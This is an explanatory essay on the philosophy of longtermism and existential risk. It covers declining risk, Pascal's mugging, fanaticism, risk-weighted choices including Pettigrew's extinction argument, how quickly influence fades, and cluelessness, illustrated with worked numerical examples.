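The seemingly neutral assumption of a constant extinction risk implies near-certainty about the distant future. At economist Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1% a year, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving a century, but only one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. In a follow-up post, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Rendall finds the chance for a century plausible but the chance for 10,000 years much too low. Economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's rate is at least ten times too high. If we consider Stern's rate and a rate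 one-tenth as high equally likely, the chance of surviving 10,000 years rises to about 18%, almost all of it from the possibility that the lower rate is right.

Some dangers also don't recur. If superintelligence is impossible, or if we survive its arrival, we may never face that risk again. Rendall gives a 5% to 10% chance that something will ensure our long-term survival, and calls this a subjective judgement.

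History gives some evidence that risk can change. Our species has existed for about 3,000 centuries, so the risk can't have been 20% in each of them. If it is 20% now, it must have risen recently. One commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* argued that a rise followed by a fall is then not much more surprising than a rise that lasts forever. Another replied that the risk might also oscillate or wander, and that many such patterns would keep it high. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the Simple Model to more realistic patterns of risk.

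We don't have to be confident in lasting safety for it to dominate the calculation. Suppose this century's risk is 20%, and we think there is a 99% chance that it will stay at 20% forever and a 1% chance that it will fall to one in a million from next century onwards. In the risky future, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1 centuries. In the safe one, it is worth about 20,000. The expected value is

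0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 20,000 ≈ 200 centuries,

which is 2,000 times what the Simple Model gives. This is Chappell's main criticism of Thorstad. Someone who shows that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false has not shown that the expected stakes are low.

A commenter objected that believing in lasting safety is also overconfident, because it means assigning a minute risk to some distant century. But our estimate of the risk should fall if we survive. In the example, if humanity survives fifty centuries, the probability that it is in the safe future rises from 1% to over 99%, because a constant 20% risk would almost certainly have killed it by then.

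The commenter later withdrew the objection for a different reason. If the risk in the Nth century is about 1/N, it never becomes implausibly small, yet the expected length of the future grows without limit, though very slowly. If the risk is one in five this century, one in six in the next and so on, humanity can expect to survive only about 58 of the next ten million centuries. Under a constant 20% risk, it can expect to survive four. If the value of each century also grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, the future is worth about 40 million present centuries, compared with 20 under the constant risk. So a slow decline in risk is enough to make the expected future vast only if value also grows.

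Bentham's Bulldog treats Thorstad's corrections as discounts on Bostrom's numbers. If there is a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and a 10% chance that nothing else kills us first, the expected value of safety work falls by a factor of 100. A 1% chance that our descendants will try to create as many people as possible reduces it by another factor of 100. An estimate of 10⁵² future lives would still leave 10⁴⁸ after both discounts, but Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate, 10¹⁴, would leave only 10¹⁰, about as many people as are alive today.

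These replies also give longtermists more to defend. One reader of the post pointed out that the original case needed only dangerous technology and a large future, whereas the repaired case also needs a technology that can remove almost all other risks. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad objects that longtermists must argue for even a 1% credence in such a future, not assume it. In the example with a safe and a risky future, a credence of one in 200,000 in the safe future would only double the Simple Model's value of 0.1 centuries, and a credence of one in a million would raise it by a fifth.

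## Should small chances of vast value decide what we do?

Bostrom estimated in 2003 that a century of delay loses 10³⁸ possible lives. Suppose that at least as many lives depend on humanity's survival, and that someone can make survival more likely by one part in 10²⁸. That is about the chance of a fair coin landing heads 93 times in a row. The expected gain is

10³⁸ × 10⁻²⁸ = 10¹⁰ lives,

which is more than the number of people now alive. Someone who maximises expected value should therefore prefer this sliver of probability to saving everyone alive for certain, if saving them did nothing for later generations. Whatever present good we choose for the comparison, a large enough future will outweigh it at some minute probability.

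Bostrom's short dialogue "Pascal's Mugging" (2009) is about this problem. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a magical gift of extra happy life. Pascal is almost sure the man is lying. But Pascal maximises expected value, and the mugger can keep increasing the promised gift until it outweighs Pascal's doubts, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

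Pascal could have kept his wallet if he had lowered his estimate of the chance that the mugger would deliver as fast as the promised reward grew. This reply works less well against the astronomical waste argument, because the number of stars doesn't depend on what anybody promises. But we can be more confident that the stars exist than that a particular donation will help anyone reach them.

### Reckless or timid?

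Sensible theories that refuse such bets are surprisingly hard to find. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that you are dying and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the reward by ten and makes it only 0.1% less likely, so each looks like a good deal. You make 50,000 swaps and die that night, because your final ticket had less than one chance in 10²¹ of giving you any extra life.

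There are three ways to respond. Under a *reckless* theory, you should give up any certain good, however large, for a tiny chance of a sufficiently enormous one. Under a *timid* theory, you may refuse one of the swaps, however much the devil raises the reward and however little he lowers its probability. Under a *non-transitive* theory, every swap can be an improvement without the last ticket being better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas focus on the first two and find both implausible.

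Total utilitarians who maximise expected value are reckless about creating good lives, but they can't stop at 10³⁸ lives. If a tiny chance of a large finite reward is better than a certain good, the same chance of an infinite reward must be better still. A reckless utilitarian who gave any credence to a way of creating infinitely many happy lives would have to make that her priority. She might still want humanity to survive, but only because survivors could look for the infinite reward. This is one reason why it matters that Bostrom set infinite cases aside in 2003.

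The most natural way to be timid is to put a ceiling on value, as in the common-sense utopia MacAskill and Assadi describe. But suppose ten billion years of happy life would bring you very close to the ceiling, and consider two bets on a coin toss.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | 10¹⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| Second bet | 10⁸⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

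The timid theory can recommend the first bet, even though a coin toss is not a long shot, because the extra 70 orders of magnitude add almost nothing while the extra second of misery counts in full. A ceiling can also favour some long shots. A near-perfect society might have to choose between a policy that helps everyone and one that helps a few people only if an unlikely conspiracy theory about a terrible past is true. The second policy could win, because extra help counts for much only if a terrible past has kept total value well below the ceiling.

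*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a blog post prompted by the paradox, suggests that we needn't choose. It treats decision theory as a tool that people managed without for most of history and can set aside without being irrational when it gives bad results. That may be the right attitude to the devil in the paradox, but it is less helpful to a donor who wants to know whether the tool fails for her own decision.

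### The case for fanaticism

Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) defends roughly what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. In his example, you can give $2,000 to a charity that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or you can fund speculative research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter, which might allow infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. A fanatic would fund the research even if the chance that the donation makes the difference were one in 10¹⁰⁰ and the malaria charity could save a billion people.

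Wilkinson grants that this sounds absurd, but he doesn't trust our intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false-positive rate was one in 100 as when it was one in a million.

Wilkinson then argues that rejecting fanaticism is worse. Suppose you wouldn't give up the certainty of saving one life for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving any number of lives, however large. If you would give up some smaller good for that chance, your preferences change when we multiply all the payoffs by the same number, which he considers arbitrary when each life has the same value. If you wouldn't give up even the smallest good, then somewhere between one in a trillion and certainty there are two almost identical probabilities such that no reward at the lower one, however large, is better than a trivial reward at the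 higher one.

People who reject fanaticism may also need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were before giving to charity. Suppose, for example, that value has a ceiling. If the ancient Egyptians were very happy, the world is closer to that ceiling, so a gamble on future lives is worth less. Wilkinson finds it absurd that events we can't affect should change which gamble is better. Average utilitarians have a similar problem, but this one also affects total utilitarians if they limit the weight they give to vast totals.

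The first half of his dilemma seems easier to accept. Many people are more cautious when more lives are at stake, and they don't think this commits them to valuing the last life less than the first. But anyone who reasons this way has given up maximising expected value, and so has also given up the simple multiplication that made existential risk their overwhelming priority.

### Could we ignore tiny probabilities?

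The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that we should treat very small probabilities as zero. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of this idea. Smith points out that people have limited time and can't calculate every probability exactly, so any practical rule has to allow a margin of error around zero. In the version he prefers, the margin can shrink to fit the gamble, so it doesn't rule out fanaticism. Monton argues that maximising expected value works well in the long run, but that we live only once, and not long enough to expect to win a one-in-a-trillion bet.

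Wilkinson replies to Smith that a margin of error needs its own margin of error, and so on until we may ignore everything. He replies to Monton that the fate of the world depends on the choices of countless people, who together can make far more bets than one person.

A more basic difficulty with ignoring small probabilities is that an outcome's probability depends on how finely we describe it. An even chance of ten happy years seems too large to ignore, but those years could go in trillions of slightly different ways, each very unlikely. Beckstead and Thomas revise the rule to ignore only the best and worst extremes of a gamble, except to break ties. Even under the revised rule, creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

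The repaired rule may not give its supporters what they want. Suppose the threshold is one in a billion, the risk of extinction is 10%, and a donor can cut that risk by one in a trillion. Whatever she does, the probability of survival is about 90% and the probability of extinction is about 10%, so she can ignore neither. Under the rule, she has to compare the two options in the usual way, and 10³⁸ lives multiplied by one in a trillion is still 10²⁶ lives.

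She would have to ignore small probabilities of *making a difference* to escape this result. But if ten million donors did the same, and each could cut the risk by one in ten billion, they would all keep their money, although together they could have cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point.

### Does the argument need tiny probabilities?

The people who worry most about existential risk think it is far from tiny. Ord puts it at one in six, and *High risk, low reward* cites a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100, from participants in a 2008 Oxford conference. If governments could halve a risk that large, doing so would be much more like building flood defences than like paying Pascal's mugger.

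To estimate one person's effect on the risk, Tarsney considers what $1 million could achieve. It pays for about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of all the work humanity will do in the next thousand years at present levels. If all that work together would raise our chance of surviving those thousand years by one percentage point, the $1 million would raise it by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is the figure Tarsney uses. His figures are deliberately low, and he derives higher ones from other people's estimates.

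He compares this with the 10,000 years of healthy life that $1 million spent on vitamin A supplements in poor countries could gain. The last column below shows how long a population of ten billion healthy people would have to last, after the thousand years, for the spending on survival to do as much good.

| Source of the estimate | Cut in risk from $1 million | Time humanity must last |
|---|---|---|
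| Tarsney's low estimate | 1 in 50 trillion | 50 million years |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, lowest biological risk | 1 in 16 trillion | 16 million years |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, highest biological risk | 1 in 1.25 billion | 1,250 years |
| Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours | 1 in 10 million | 10 years |

These estimates differ by a factor of five million. Tarsney warns against taking any of them too seriously, but the difference matters a great deal to the charge of fanaticism. On Todd's estimate, a million donors giving $1 million each would together cut the risk by ten percentage points, if every gift worked equally well. Each donor would be like a voter in a large election, unlikely to decide the result alone but part of a group that does. On Tarsney's low estimate, the same trillion dollars would cut the risk by one in 50 million. Even the whole campaign would then almost certainly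 make no difference, and only the vast size of the future could justify it.

### Would a cautious person prefer extinction?

The future could also turn out terribly. A utilitarian who maximises expected value will accept some chance of that in return for a larger chance of a wonderful future, but many people think it rational to give extra weight to the worst outcomes. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of such choices, risk-weighted expected utility, you start with the value of the worst outcome and add each possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p^1.5, you are moderately cautious, and would rather have 36 units of value for certain than an even chance of 100 or nothing.

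Suppose that humanity's survival has a 60% chance of leading to a future worth 100 and a 40% chance of leading to one worth −100, while painless extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is 20. The cautious person starts from −100 and adds the possible improvement of 200, multiplied by 0.6^1.5:

−100 + 0.465 × 200 = −7.

So she prefers extinction. She would prefer survival only if the good future had a probability of more than 63%.

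Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, reaches the same result with odds that look much better. He imagines a blissful future and a miserable one, each with ten billion people for a billion years. The blissful future has a probability of one in 100,000, and the miserable one is a hundred times less likely. Nearly all the remaining probability goes to a mediocre future. Donating to an imaginary Happy Future Fund reduces the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 and makes all three futures slightly more likely. In expectation, that adds about a billion years of blissful life. Yet a moderately cautious person should give her money to the Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a painless end to humanity.

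This is because her caution makes her discount unlikely rewards the most. She gives the blissful future a weight of (1/100,000)^1.5, or about 3 in 100 million. She gives the miserable future a weight of about 15 in 100 million, five times as much, although it is a hundred times less likely.

This makes the result sensitive to a number that Pettigrew doesn't defend at length. Suppose the blissful future has a probability of 1% and the miserable one 0.01%, so the odds are still a hundred to one. The same person now gives the blissful future almost seven times as much weight as the miserable one, and should donate to the Happy Future Fund. In his model, the recommendation switches when the blissful future's probability is about one in 10,000. His argument therefore works best against people who think a wonderful future is very unlikely but want to gamble on it anyway.

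Pettigrew suggests that even incautious people should choose cautiously for others. He imagines the leader of eight mountaineers roped together. Five of them would risk a serious fall to reach the summit and three would not, and he thinks the leader should turn back. According to *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Buchak holds the stronger view that moral choices require a high degree of risk avoidance by default, especially when they mostly affect future people.

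Critics reply that we may not have to consider other people's attitudes to risk at all, and that the non-identity problem makes it especially hard to do so for future people. The mountaineers exist whether they climb or turn back, but our choice affects which future people will exist, and extinction would leave none of them to benefit from our caution.

A longtermist could also argue that art, science and other achievements make the good future better than its pleasures alone would. On Pettigrew's figures, these achievements would have to make that future more than 2.5 times as valuable to change the moderately cautious person's choice. For someone slightly more cautious, with an exponent of 1.6, even a factor of eight would not be enough. The longtermist might do better to work on making bad futures less likely. In Pettigrew's model, shifting some effort to that work quickly reverses the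 moderately cautious person's preference, though not a more cautious person's.

In the published version, Pettigrew presents all this as a challenge to longtermism, not as an argument for hastening extinction. This kind of caution also doesn't prevent fanaticism. A chance of one in 10²⁸ gets a weight of one in 10⁴², so the cautious person needs a reward 10¹⁴ times as large before she takes the bet, but she will still take it for some finite reward.

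### How quickly does our influence fade?

Even if $1 million helps humanity survive the next thousand years, something may later cancel the effect. A war or a disease might destroy the civilisation that we saved. Or we might fail to save it, and another intelligent species might evolve and take its place. In either case, it no longer matters what we did. Tarsney builds a model around these "exogenous nullifying events", which happen at a rate of r per year. The expected value of the donation is

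p × ∫ V(t) e^(−rt) dt,

where p is the increase in the probability of surviving the first thousand years, t the number of years after that, and V(t) the value of civilisation in year t. The term e^(−rt) is the probability that nothing has yet cancelled our influence.

If humanity spreads through space at a constant speed, V(t) grows roughly as t³. The integral is then proportional to 1/r⁴, so dividing r by ten makes the donation 10,000 times as valuable. With Tarsney's low estimate of p, the donation and the health programme do equal good when r is about 1.3% per century, which is his threshold.

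Nobody knows r, and because of the fourth power, unlikely values of r can determine the answer. Suppose we are 99.9% sure that r is ten times the threshold, where the donation does only a ten-thousandth as much good as the health programme. We give a 0.1% chance to r being a tenth of the threshold, where the donation does 10,000 times as much good. On average, the donation does ten times as much good as the health programme, and nearly all of that comes from the 0.1% chance. The chance that both r is that low and the money saves humanity is about one in 50,000 trillion.

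This is why Tarsney gives a mixed verdict. The case for longtermism looks robust if we maximise expected value and are willing to rely on minuscule probabilities, but on some plausible views of the world, the case depends on them. He considers only the very long run, so he leaves out the further benefit of work that also protects people in the next few centuries.

### What if we can't tell whether we are helping?

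The philosopher G. E. Moore wrote in 1903 that no rational person would base a choice on forecasts more than a few centuries ahead. Tarsney's model allows for our influence fading over time, but it still assumes that the donation makes survival more likely rather than less.

In her 2016 paper "Cluelessness", Hilary Greaves asked when we can make assumptions like this. If you help a stranger across the road, you slightly change the timing of their day, and eventually the identities of many people not yet born. One of them might be a tyrant, but a tyrant is just as likely to be born if you don't help, so Greaves thinks you can ignore this possibility. She finds it much harder to know what to do when there are real reasons on both sides, a situation she calls "complex cluelessness". For example, preventing deaths from malaria may affect population growth, the economy and politics for generations.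 Some of these effects could be good and others bad, and we have no obvious way to weigh them.

One response is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Suppose we can say only that a project's effect on the chance of survival lies between a fall of two in a trillion and a rise of three in a trillion. If 10³⁸ lives are at stake, the expected effect ranges from a loss of 2 × 10²⁶ lives to a gain of 3 × 10²⁶. Saving a billion people along the way would barely change either figure. The size of the future doesn't help us decide whether to go ahead, because it multiplies the possible harm as much as the possible good.

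In a 2025 series of essays, Anthony DiGiovanni argued that our ignorance goes deeper, because we have never thought of many possible consequences and can describe others only vaguely. Someone listing the main threats to humanity in 1900 would have left out nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. DiGiovanni thinks we can't assume that the unforeseen benefits and harms cancel out. If he is right, our estimates of an action's total effect should often be too imprecise for us to tell whether it does more good than harm.

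These worries seem to apply less to extinction than to a new law or moral ideal, because extinction lasts without anybody's help. We can also decide to prevent an engineered virus from killing everyone in 2050 without predicting politics in the year 10,000. We only need to know what would stop the virus and to believe that humanity's future is more likely to be good than bad.

That answers the worry about distant effects better than the worry about near ones. A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses might produce a vaccine or cause an outbreak. Suppose its work has a 51% chance of cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected cut is one in 50 billion, which would be worth 2 × 10²⁷ lives if 10³⁸ were at stake. But if we have the percentages reversed, the laboratory does that much expected harm. Researchers can at least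 study its safety record and improve its precautions, but they can't run experiments to learn how its work will affect the next million years.

How much this helps depends on the risk. Looking for dangerous asteroids is very unlikely to cause human extinction, but Ord estimates that natural risks are only a small part of the total. AI is the largest part in his estimates, and it is much harder to know whether a project to reduce that risk will help. Research that makes AI systems easier to control may also make them more useful, and so encourage companies to build powerful ones sooner.
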